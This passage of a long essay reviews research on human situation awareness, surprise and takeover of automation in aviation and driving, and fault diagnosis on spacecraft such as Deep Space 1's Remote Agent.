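where U is understanding, D is the demand on attention and S is its supply. A pilot who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 gets 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If the same pilot flies an easier mission and rates demand at 3, with the other ratings unchanged, the score becomes 5 − (3 − 4) = 6. It has doubled although the pilot reports understanding no more than before. This is the usual criticism of SART, that it measures workload as much as awareness. Taylor and Selcon offered the formula only as an initial hypothesis and thought it might be better to keep the three ratings apart.

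In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM were both reliable and predicted performance about equally well. Green and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues, for the same conclusion. Endsley also judged SAGAT better at detecting differences between designs and found that SPAM's questions sometimes interfered with the task. Because she invented SAGAT, independent support for her finding on prediction is useful. The choice of method is also partly practical, since SAGAT requires pausing the task, which a test team cannot do with a real aircraft in flight.

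Self-ratings did much worse. An earlier meta-analysis by Endsley, from 2020, found that SART did not predict people's scores on objective questions. SART predicts performance only weakly, and a similar rating scale for infantry did not predict it at all. People can't report on what they have failed to notice. The crew of Flight 401 would presumably have rated their awareness of altitude quite highly until the last few seconds. Another problem with ratings given after the event is that people know how it turned out. Venturino and two colleagues re-examined an American missile trial and found that pilots' ratings of their awareness closely followed their success in the mission.

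Endsley suspected that self-ratings mainly measure confidence. Self-ratings are still useful because confidence affects whether people seek more information or accept an alarm. A large gap between confidence and scores on objective questions may be the most dangerous test result, and researchers can detect it only if they collect both measures.

### Circular explanations and folk models

In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), John Flach accepted the phenomenon that pilots described but objected to using it as a cause. An investigator infers from a crew's wrong response that they lost awareness, then explains the response by the loss of awareness. This explanation is circular, and it can be given after any accident. It also feels complete, so the investigator may stop before asking what the display showed or why a reasonable person would have believed it.

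The hospital study is open to this criticism because its raters began with the critical action and worked backwards to the awareness behind it. SAGAT avoids the problem because researchers obtain the score from separate questions before the outcome is known. Taylor and Selcon pointed out that a smaller circularity remains, since researchers assume that awareness involves memory, measure it by recall, and then treat good recall as evidence of good awareness. Researchers can avoid this by showing that the score predicts something else, such as whether the person later prevents a collision. The meta-analyses provide evidence of this, though a correlation with performance could also arise because skilled people are good at both recall and the task.

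Nine years later, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They classed "situation awareness", along with "complacency", as a folk model, meaning an everyday label that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such labels replace one large unexplained term with another, whereas a scientific explanation would break the behaviour down into parts that someone could examine. The labels are also hard to prove wrong, because any failure can count as a loss of awareness, and they spread easily from their original setting to all others. The longer a label is used, the more people take agreement about its use as evidence that it refers to something.

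Flight 401 illustrates the complaint. Saying that the crew lost situation awareness adds nothing to the fact that nobody was watching the altimeter. The useful explanation is how the autopilot and its warnings were designed and how the crew divided the work.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in a 2008 paper that defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They pointed to a large body of experiments in which awareness was measured separately from performance and behaved differently from it, which could not happen if the term were just a folk synonym for "did badly". In one of Endsley's experiments on automation, people who monitored a fully automated system understood the situation less well than people who did part of the work themselves. Parasuraman and his colleagues also stressed that working out the state of a system is a different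 task from choosing what to do about it, and that a person can fail at either one alone. Predictions that a given display will raise SAGAT scores can be falsified, and some have been.

The reply succeeds on the experiments, but it is a weaker defense of how investigators and journalists often use the term. Dekker and Hollnagel were right that a phrase can have a respectable laboratory meaning and still explain nothing in an accident report. The taxonomy helps a little here, because "failed to observe available data" at least prompts the investigator to ask why, though classifying the error doesn't answer that question.

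### Is awareness in the head?

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock thought that Endsley had defined situation awareness wrongly. They published their argument in *Human Factors* in 1995, and an earlier version appears in Gilson and colleagues' edited volume. They defined situation awareness as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness". They saw it as a capacity to find out what matters and act on it, and the mental snapshot that SAGAT measures as one of its products.

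Smith and Hancock built on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, in which the environment informs a person's knowledge, knowledge directs action, and action samples or changes the environment. On this account, a skilled person's awareness is what stays constant as the cycle repeats. Air traffic controllers speak of "losing the picture", and experienced ones can often tell when it is happening. Smith and Hancock argued that this would be hard to explain if awareness were just the picture, and that something must both build the picture and check it.

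They also argue that someone outside the operator has to set the task and the criteria for doing it well. Otherwise, whatever the operator happened to notice could count as the goal, and everyone's awareness would be perfect.

Smith and Hancock sketched what this constant might look like for air traffic control, using a graph with the distance between two aircraft on one axis and their relative speed on the other. Two aircraft ten nautical miles apart have ten minutes before they meet if they are closing at 60 knots, but only one minute at 600 knots. In one region of the graph the controller can leave the pair alone, in another the controller must give an instruction, and in a small third region the pilots must take evasive action. As the aircraft fly, the pair traces a path across the graph, and the direction of the path gives warning of trouble ahead. The same graph works for any pair in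 any part of the sky. Smith and Hancock claimed only that it describes what competent controllers are adapted to, not that controllers have such a graph in their heads.

Endsley's theory already included goals, an outside standard of relevance and the feedback from action to perception. She used a separate term, situation assessment, for the process of acquiring awareness. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she rejected the common description of her model as a one-way sequence from data to decision and insisted that it was cyclical. Much of this dispute is about which part of an agreed cycle should be called situation awareness. A practical problem remains, because two controllers could give identical answers at a freeze while one is much better at noticing that the next minute will not go as expected. Endsley's Level 3 questions capture some of that difference,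 but they measure what the controller predicts, not how quickly the controller would discover that the prediction was wrong.

Neville Stanton and colleagues moved further from the individual in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006), which treats a whole working system, such as the people and equipment of a warship's operations room, as the thing that has awareness. One person may know the course of an unidentified aircraft, another may know the rules for challenging it, and its height may be on a screen without anyone remembering it. Nobody needs the complete picture if the right information reaches the right place in time. People will rightly see different things in the same scene because they have different jobs, and one part of the system can make up for a gap in another. The theory's method maps the pieces of information used in each phase of a task, the links between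 them, and who or what uses each piece.

This has advantages for studying teams. Endsley's definition of team awareness requires every member to have the awareness their responsibilities demand, so if two people need the same item, one knowing it perfectly does not make up for the other not knowing it. The definition helps identify who lacked information, but not how it should have reached them. In the case of the half-prepared syringe, what the nurse and the anaesthetist knew would together have been enough, and the fault lay in the communication between them.

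Endsley replied in 2015 that a display holds information but isn't aware of anything. Someone has to perceive and understand what it shows before the information can affect a decision. If a system knows whatever its screens show, then the Flight 401 cockpit was aware of its altitude until the plane crashed. A defender of the distributed view could fairly answer that the cockpit's network had plainly failed, because the altitude never reached anyone who could use it. But the defender would then be conceding that the critical failure was that a person didn't look.

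### What would separate the views

Most existing studies cannot show which of these positions is correct, because a well-designed workplace tends to improve individual knowledge, the flow of information and performance at the same time. An experiment would have to separate these effects.

To address Flach's and Dekker and Hollnagel's objections, researchers could measure operators' skill, workload and attention separately, take SAGAT scores before a critical event, and test whether adding those scores improves predictions of what happens next. If it didn't, "awareness" would be a convenient label for the combination of skill, workload and attention. If the scores predicted specific mistakes, so that a controller who identified the wrong pair of aircraft on a Level 3 question went on to redirect that pair, it would be hard to dismiss the concept.

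To test Smith and Hancock's view, researchers could match operators whose answers during the freeze are equally accurate, resume the simulation and, without telling them, change something they had all assumed, such as how fast one aircraft can climb. If performance depends mostly on the stored picture, the matched operators should do about equally well. Large, repeatable differences in how soon they notice the change would support the view that awareness is a capacity for staying in touch with the environment. SPAM may be better suited to this test than SAGAT because people score better on it when they find answers quickly.

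The easiest way to test the distributed theory is to break a link in the system. In a control room where one operator knows something another needs to know, an experimenter could delay the message between them without changing anyone's displays. Both theories predict trouble if the second operator's awareness score falls. The experimenter could then give the second operator a machine that acts correctly on the missing information without alerting anyone. If the system still coped with surprises just as well while the people in it scored poorly, Stanton and his colleagues would have shown that a system's awareness can exceed that of its members. If it coped only until something happened that the machine's designers had not foreseen, the people's knowledge would still matter.

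## How people handle surprise and take back control, 1989 to 2026

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders to learn how they chose between options under time pressure in difficult fires. Most said they had not compared options at all, though Klein had expected them to compare at least two. In roughly four-fifths of the 150 or so decisions the team examined, the commander had recognised what kind of fire it was and taken the first workable action that came to mind. Klein called this process recognition-primed decision in a 1989 account.

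The commander first matches the situation to a familiar type, which comes with cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next and a usual response. The commander then imagines carrying out that response, and either uses it, adjusts it, or drops it and tries the next one.

People can test an action by imagining it, but they can miss problems that depend on details they forget to include. In one of Klein's cases, a fire crew had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had fallen from a motorway overpass onto the supports of a road sign. The officer in charge considered a rescue harness and then a strap, but rejected both because he pictured them straining her back as his crew lifted her. He then pictured a ladder belt, saw no problem and used it. But ladder belts are sized for firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman slid out of hers, though colleagues below caught her.

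Most of the evidence comes from interviews after the event, when people may have forgotten options they considered for a second or two. Klein later agreed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic about intuition, that expert recognition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had plenty of feedback. Pilots get plenty of feedback on ordinary landings but hardly any on double engine failures.

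### Keeping or replacing a wrong picture

Recognition can also reveal that something is wrong. In another of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected from such a fire. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered everyone out. Shortly afterwards, the floor collapsed over the basement, where the main fire was burning.

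Klein and three colleagues described this side of expertise in their 2007 data/frame theory. A frame is a story, map or plan that connects separate observations and gives them meaning. Frames overlap with the mental models in Endsley's theory, but the data/frame theory focuses on what people do when an observation does not fit. According to Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, people can decide that the observation is mistaken and keep the frame, add detail to the frame until the observation fits, or replace the frame.

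Replacing a frame, the person's current picture of the situation, takes the most effort, and people tend to avoid it. They may also have no other frame to use, and then they react to one reading after another without a plan. Keeping a frame is often sensible, since instruments do fail and one odd reading is weak evidence against a picture that has worked for hours. The theory does not specify how much contrary evidence a person needs before giving up a frame, so it is better at describing the choice than predicting it.

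Landman applies the theory to Flash Airlines Flight 604, which crashed in 2004. The captain had begun a long climbing turn to the left, and the aircraft then rolled to the right too slowly for him to feel it. When the first officer told him that they were turning right, he sounded surprised and seemed to accept it, but he then rolled further right. In Landman's interpretation, he still pictured a left turn and read the artificial horizon to match. This is plausible but not established, because investigators disagreed about the cause of the crash. Landman did reproduce the error with non-pilots. She led them to expect a particular bank angle, then asked them to level the aircraft using the instruments. Some steered the wrong way, too quickly for panic to explain it.

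### Startle and surprise

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) separates startle from surprise, two terms that pilots and investigators often use interchangeably. Startle is a reflex in which a bang or a flash makes a person blink, tense up and stop what they are doing. The first signs appear within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and stress follows if the danger seems real. Surprise is slower and comes from a mismatch between an observation and the active frame. A pilot who expects lightning in a thunderstorm may still be startled when it strikes, while a screen that goes blank for no apparent reason may surprise the same pilot without startling them.

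Their model starts from a loop in which a person perceives something, appraises it and acts, which gives them something new to perceive. A startle needs only a fast, nearly automatic appraisal of whether there is a threat, while a surprise needs a slow one, in which the person works out what would explain the observation. Stress harms slow appraisal most, because it occupies working memory, makes it harder to switch between tasks and draws attention from the plan to whatever looks threatening. Someone who is startled and surprised at the same time therefore finds it harder to work out what is happening.

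Surprise appears to be much more common than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites a count of reports to the voluntary US safety scheme from 1994 to 2013, in which 902 reports involved surprise and 134 involved startle. Landman came to think that surprise also mattered more. "I don't think any plane has ever crashed due to a flinch response," she told Heather Montague, and she blamed the combination of high stress and an unsolved mismatch.

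A later experiment from her group complicates this. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, put 26 professional pilots through eight scenarios in a moving simulator, including a lightning strike, a blank display and cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. They answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise ratings had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for startle and scenario.

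The startle effect is small, about 200 milliseconds between the lowest and highest ratings, whereas the engine failure scenario added 257 milliseconds regardless of the pilot's ratings. The test also covered only the first 28 seconds after each event, and sorting odd numbers from even ones is a poor measure of whether someone has understood a fault. Chen and colleagues suggest that their surprising events may have been too easy to explain. The result is evidence about spare mental capacity just after an event and does not test Landman's claim about the following minutes.

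### The same emergency, announced and unannounced

In 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether rehearsing emergencies prepares crews for real ones. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them three emergencies that airline training already required: an aerodynamic stall, a wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the form familiar from training and without warning, in conditions more like a real flight.

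When the events came in the form the pilots had rehearsed, they responded correctly and in much the same way. When the same events came unannounced, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely, and some pilots took exceptionally long to act. Casner and his colleagues concluded that training had given pilots plenty of practice in responding to events but little in recognising them. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall can skip what Klein describes as the first step, recognising the situation.

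Casner's team did not check how surprised the pilots were. In a 2014 experiment by Jeffery Schroeder and colleagues, 78% of pilots made errors in a stall recovery they had practised many times, after the experimenters led them to expect something else. But that study did not compare the unexpected stall with an expected one. Landman, Groen and colleagues checked how surprised pilots were and compared unexpected stalls with expected ones in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017).

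Twenty airline pilots with an average of nearly 7,000 flying hours practised recoveries and then met the same stall twice, once with warning and once by surprise. Half of them had the warned stall first. For that stall, the experimenters told the pilots that it would come as they crossed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, they said that the session had moved on to illusions of balance, and asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale beside the throttles. A simulated tailwind then cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

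| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the standard, stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before correcting the roll | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The average time to the first response doubled, from 2.02 to 4.12 seconds. Ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10. Anxiety hardly changed, so fear probably did not cause the errors.

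The sickness scale is a more serious complication. Pilots who were looking down would have reacted later even without being surprised, and by then a wing may have dropped, which tempts a pilot to correct the roll first. Some of the difference in the second row could therefore be due to distraction. Real surprises often catch people looking elsewhere, as several of the pilots remarked, but the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction. All twenty pilots recovered safely both times. They lost an average of 186 feet more altitude in the unexpected stall, which would matter near the ground but hardly at all in cruise.

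### Air France 447 and US Airways 1549

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. In its final report, the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed from recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed two years later.

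Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The loss of reliable speeds also removed the protection that normally prevents an Airbus pilot from stalling the aircraft. The co-pilot who was flying said he had the controls. He corrected a roll and pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded briefly. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speeds. Holding the previous attitude and thrust would probably have been enough, since all the speed readings were valid again within about a minute.

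The aircraft was by then climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The second co-pilot told the first to watch his speed and go back down, and the first eased the climb but did not end it. At 2:10:51 the stall warning returned, this time for 54 seconds, and neither man ever mentioned it. The first co-pilot applied full power and kept pulling back. Near 38,000 feet the wings could no longer support the aircraft, and it began to fall with its nose still up.

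The captain came back at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data the warning relied on. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose enough to restart the warning. He said he had the impression they were going at a crazy speed, and he briefly extended the air brakes. Everyone aboard died in the crash, and the recording ends at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

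According to the BEA, startle played a major part in the first seconds, and airline training had not prepared the crew for a fundamental surprise. Landman places more weight on the frame. Pilots had learned a lot about the danger of flying too fast at high altitude but had hardly practised stalls there, so overspeed came to mind most readily, and stress made that explanation harder to abandon. The remark about a crazy speed fits her account. Flach's charge of circularity applies partly to both explanations, but not to the evidence about the cockpit's design. The BEA found that the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, disappeared and reappeared and at times directed the pilots to raise the nose. It asked regulators to reconsider the bars and how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

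On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia in New York. Both engines of the Airbus A320 lost almost all their thrust. Ten seconds later Captain Chesley Sullenberger was starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before the crew reached that step in the checklist. He then took the controls from the first officer, who began the checklist for a double engine failure. It was designed for a much higher altitude, and the first officer had time for only about a third of it.

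Sullenberger considered returning to LaGuardia, then Teterboro in New Jersey, and judged that the aircraft could reach neither. He took the options one at a time and tested each against the height he had left, much as Klein's commanders did. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people on board survived. When US investigators had pilots repeat the flight in a simulator, some who immediately turned back reached a runway, but a run that allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do ended in a crash.

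The two outcomes reflect the crews' circumstances as well as their quality. Sullenberger saw the birds and felt the engines fail, in daylight, with working instruments and with the stall protection still active, partly because of the generator. Although his problem was severe and the Air France crew's was minor, he knew within seconds what was wrong, while they had contradictory evidence.

### What people miss when they supervise automation

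The Air France co-pilots had been watching an autopilot fly until they had to take over, while Sullenberger's first officer had been flying by hand. Nadine Sarter and David Woods spent much of the 1990s studying how crews keep track of automated systems such as autopilots. A mode is one of the ways an automated system can behave, and a mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one.

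In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew most likely entered 3.3 to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where 3.3 meant 3,300 feet a minute, a descent about four times as steep as they intended. Both modes used the same knob and the same display window.

Modes can also change without a command from the crew, as when an autopilot reaches its target altitude. Sarter and two other colleagues later tracked the eyes of twenty 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots checked speed and altitude far more than the mode labels, and they often missed mode changes they had not commanded. Pilots who did look at a label did not always work out what it implied.

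Knowing about mode errors can mislead a crew too. Landman describes a Boeing 737 near Brisbane in 2013 that began to climb because of a mode the crew had accidentally selected. They noticed and disconnected the autopilot. When the aircraft later banked to the left, they blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off. The rudder had been slightly deflected all along, and the autopilot had compensated for it until they disconnected it.

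Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris directly tested Bainbridge's out-of-the-loop argument in 1995. Participants chose routes for a car at one of five levels of help from an expert system, a program that reasons from hand-written rules. At the first level, they worked alone. At the second, the program recommended a route; at the third, it carried out its choice if the person agreed; at the fourth, it acted unless the person objected. At the fifth, it decided on its own. The program then failed, and everyone had to work without it.

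People who had used full automation took longest to decide after the failure. They answered Level 1 questions about as well as the others but did worse at Level 2. They had seen the information but had not had to use it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing, more than inattention, had lowered their awareness. If so, telling supervisors to watch the screen more closely would help little.

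In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after the automation failed. Both declined most sharply where a system went from analysing information to choosing the action. Designers could therefore automate alarms and trend displays fairly freely and be more careful about automating decisions.

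It is unclear how far that advice holds in professional settings. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. Most laboratory participants are students who learn a simple task in an hour, whereas plant operators have years of training and work in crews. The trade-off may be real but weaker when people know the process well.

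Pilots' thinking skills seem to fade sooner than their manual ones. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a 747 simulator without its usual automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying had held up well, but they had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map.

### Taking back the wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars get less training than any of these groups and often have only seconds to respond. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies of takeover time, the interval between a request or a hazard and the driver's first action. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but the results of individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they had already done one takeover in the experiment and when the request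 came by sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at another task.

A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers more than 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. Designing for the mean takeover time would also fail a large share of drivers. Conditions that raised the mean also widened the spread, so the slowest drivers fell even further behind. A driver with a hand on the wheel may still not understand the scene. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation disengaged.

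Drivers in these experiments also usually hear a request to take over, so they know that something needs attention. The safety driver in Tempe, whose test car struck a pedestrian in 2018, got no useful warning and had to notice that the car was failing.

Endsley returned to the subject in 2023 with "Ironies of artificial intelligence", a successor to Bainbridge's paper. The first of her five ironies, that AI was still not very intelligent, has dated fastest. The others concern what happens as AI improves. When a system learns and adapts, people find it harder to form a mental model of it and to see its limits and biases. Those who rely on it get less practice at compensating for its mistakes. If it communicates fluently, they may trust it more than its accuracy warrants. The paper extends established findings to new systems and does not report an experiment. Even so, an update to a system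 may well make a supervisor's mental model of it wrong.

### Better cues, and sensors that estimate awareness

Much current research tries to give supervisors information through senses other than sight. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on each, from any of eight positions around the car or 14 around the drone. Participants watched camera views, wore a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard was coming from (with the screens off), or had both.

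Afterwards they rated their awareness with SART. For the car, the average score was 21.3 with screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. For the drone, it was 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with either the vest alone or both. Workload was higher for the drone than for the car, but the vest did not increase it.

People thus felt more aware with the screens dark, probably because the vest signalled the location of hazards that people with only the screens had to find for themselves. The experimenters' program had the location of every hazard, whereas a real vest could signal only what the vehicle's sensors had detected. Participants also reported the number, position and order of the hazards, but the paper gives no accuracy scores for these reports. Some of the gain may be in confidence rather than awareness, as the earlier comparisons of SART with objective tests suggest.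 Each trial lasted only seconds, and a tone marked the start of the hazard, so the study did not test whether people stay alert through an uneventful hour.

Other researchers want the machine to detect when its supervisor has lost track of what is happening. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) tested how well bodily signals predict a person's awareness. Thirty-one people did four simulated flying tasks for 24 minutes while sensors recorded their brain activity, blood flow in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The simulation froze twelve times, and each time they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness.

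The researchers fitted formulas to predict the scores from the signals and tested them on data left out of the fitting. They measured accuracy with Q², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average. Q² was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. Brain activity and eye movements were the most useful signals for predicting projection and the total.

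A score of 0.36 is good for such an indirect method, but it leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Six yes-or-no questions also give a noisy score, since a guesser gets three right on average, and this limits how well any formula could do on a single level. The zero for comprehension is still discouraging, because that was the level at which Endsley and Kiris's supervisors fell behind. A car might use such signals to detect that a driver is drowsy or looking away, but it can't yet use them to detect whether an attentive driver has misunderstood the situation.

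### Remedies with measured effects

European regulators responded to Air France 447 by changing their rules between 2016 and 2019 to require airlines to cover startle and surprise in training. There was little evidence at the time about how to do this. Airline pilots get about 16 hours a year in the simulator, and half of that is for tests that have to be standardised. Pilots also tell one another what is in the scenarios, so even the training half becomes predictable.

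Varied practice is among the best-supported ways to prepare people for surprise. Landman taught two groups of ten pilots to handle an aircraft whose engines produced unequal thrust. One group knew what was coming and practised in constant conditions, with similar exercises grouped together. The other practised the same kind of problems in mixed order, in varied conditions and with little warning. In a later test on a new problem to which the same principles applied, the second group used what they had learned more often and made more successful landings. They did no better on an unrelated surprise. Varied practice seems to help people apply a skill to new problems related to their training, but it doesn't prepare them for every surprise.

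A checklist for surprise itself could in principle apply to any event. Landman tried one with four steps: relax deliberately, call out the basic flight readings, outline the problem and make a plan. Across four difficult scenarios, twelve pilots who had learned it planned ahead and made decisions better than twelve who had not. But their immediate responses were worse, because they tended to start the checklist when they should have been flying the aircraft. An airline's simpler method was to turn the head slowly from the side window across the instruments to the other pilot, but very few pilots used it when surprised. They had received less explanation and practice, so it is unclear whether the method or the teaching was at fault.

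For drivers, sound and vibration reliably bring hands back to the wheel sooner, and in one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, combining them with a visual signal worked better than any one channel. Keeping people involved in decisions shortened recovery in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, but sacrificed some of the routine efficiency that automation provides. A display can also do part of the diagnosis. An angle-of-attack gauge, which shows how near the wing is to stalling, might have shown the Air France crew directly what they had misjudged, and the BEA recommended that regulators consider one. But the crew ignored a stall warning for 54 seconds, so they might not have looked at the gauge either.

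Almost all these effects come from small groups of people who were tested in simulators soon after training and knew that something was likely to go wrong. Landman proposed trying the methods in airline training next and then looking for an effect in flight records. That will be slow because such events are so rare that most pilots never experience one.

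## Machines that diagnose faults and switch to a safe controller, 1998 to 2024

A driver may have a few seconds to take over from a failing car, but engineers can't take over a spacecraft at Mars that quickly because their commands take between three and 22 minutes to arrive. Spacecraft designers therefore had to build much of the response to problems into the machine, using hand-written rules and models long before learned systems were good enough to consider.

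Engineers call this work fault detection, isolation and recovery. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation identifies the part responsible, and recovery restores the function, often by resetting the part or switching to a spare. The simplest detector is a limit, such as a maximum battery temperature. A more sensitive one compares a measurement with a prediction. Suppose a wheel on a spacecraft should turn at 2,000 revolutions a minute for the current it is receiving, but its sensor reads 1,400. The difference shows a fault, but not whether it is in the wheel or the sensor. To isolate the fault, the software needs other evidence, such as how fast the spacecraft is rotating.

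If the software can't resolve a serious fault, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It drops its current tasks, turns off nonessential equipment, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. Safe mode requires almost no diagnosis, so it can protect a spacecraft from faults that nobody foresaw. The equivalent fallback for an automated car is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

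Waiting has drawbacks, though. NASA's Deep Space 1 entered safe mode on 6 May 1999, and *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that its team took about a week to recover fully. Some manoeuvres can't be delayed at all. For example, a probe that shuts down while entering orbit around Saturn will fly past the planet. According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Gamble and colleagues), engineers traditionally designed only such critical sequences to continue through many faults, because the analysis was so expensive.

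### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1 was a test flight for twelve new technologies, including Remote Agent, an AI program from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Operators normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. People wrote models of the spacecraft's parts and operating rules, and general-purpose search programs reasoned from those models without learning anything from data.

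The planner turned goals into a schedule. For instance, the spacecraft had to photograph asteroids to find its position. The planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures, and added a turn if the camera was pointing the wrong way. It also followed rules such as not taking pictures while the engine was thrusting. A plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

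The executive carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, sent them one at a time and checked that the necessary conditions still held. If the plan needed a device to stay on for an hour and it shut off after ten minutes, the executive would turn it back on.

Livingstone, the diagnosis program, kept an estimate of the state of each component. It received a copy of every command and used its model to predict what the sensors should read next. When the readings differed from the prediction, it searched for the most likely combination of failures that would explain them. It could therefore infer the state of a part that had no sensor. The operators at Three Mile Island had needed to make this kind of inference about their stuck valve.

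Bernard and colleagues use the example of a camera that will not turn on to show how the programs worked together. The executive sends the command, and Livingstone predicts that the switch sensor and the current sensor will both show that the camera is on. If they don't, Livingstone identifies the most likely fault and suggests the first step of the easiest repair, perhaps repeating the command or resetting a device. The planner has left spare time in the schedule, so the original plan can continue.

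If every repair fails, the executive discards the whole plan, since later tasks may also need the camera. It puts the spacecraft in a standby state and sends the planner information about what still works. The planner makes a new plan that achieves as many of the goals as possible. If a problem were too serious for replanning, the software would wait for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

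The Remote Agent experiment began on 17 May 1999. The engineers simulated four faults, which looked real to the software. In the first, the camera's power switch was stuck on, and the planner produced a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera would use. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes the other three, which came on 21 May. Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped working. It correctly traced another fault to a sensor rather than to the device the sensor was measuring. It also switched to a different set of thrusters when one thruster stuck in the off position.

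All four were rare but foreseen events, and the models described the parts involved. The results show that the software could work out a response without a separate script for each fault, but not how it would have handled a fault outside its models. Such a fault soon occurred during the flight.

### A deadlock in flight

On the morning of 18 May, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine. The spacecraft was healthy and in no danger. Engineers used the executive's low-level commands to gather information, then stopped the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two parts of the executive were running at the same time, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

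Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the mistake in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* through an earlier one with the same structure. A monitoring routine checks whether anything on the spacecraft has changed. If nothing has, it goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If something changes after the check but before the routine falls asleep, the signal arrives while the routine is still awake and has no effect. The routine then goes to sleep and misses the change. To prevent this, programmers make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

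Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such an error because the gap is so short. The team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without encountering it. Havelund and colleagues had found the earlier mistake in 1997 with a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified copy of the software. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks, and each check then ran in at most 20 seconds. They had recommended the uninterruptible step, but their check did not cover the part of the executive that failed in flight.

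A scientist quoted by JPL said Remote Agent had listed possible reasons for the bug, but Nayak and colleagues, who worked on the software, write that engineers diagnosed it. Their account is more convincing, because Livingstone's models covered hardware such as valves and switches and could not represent a mistake in the executive's code.

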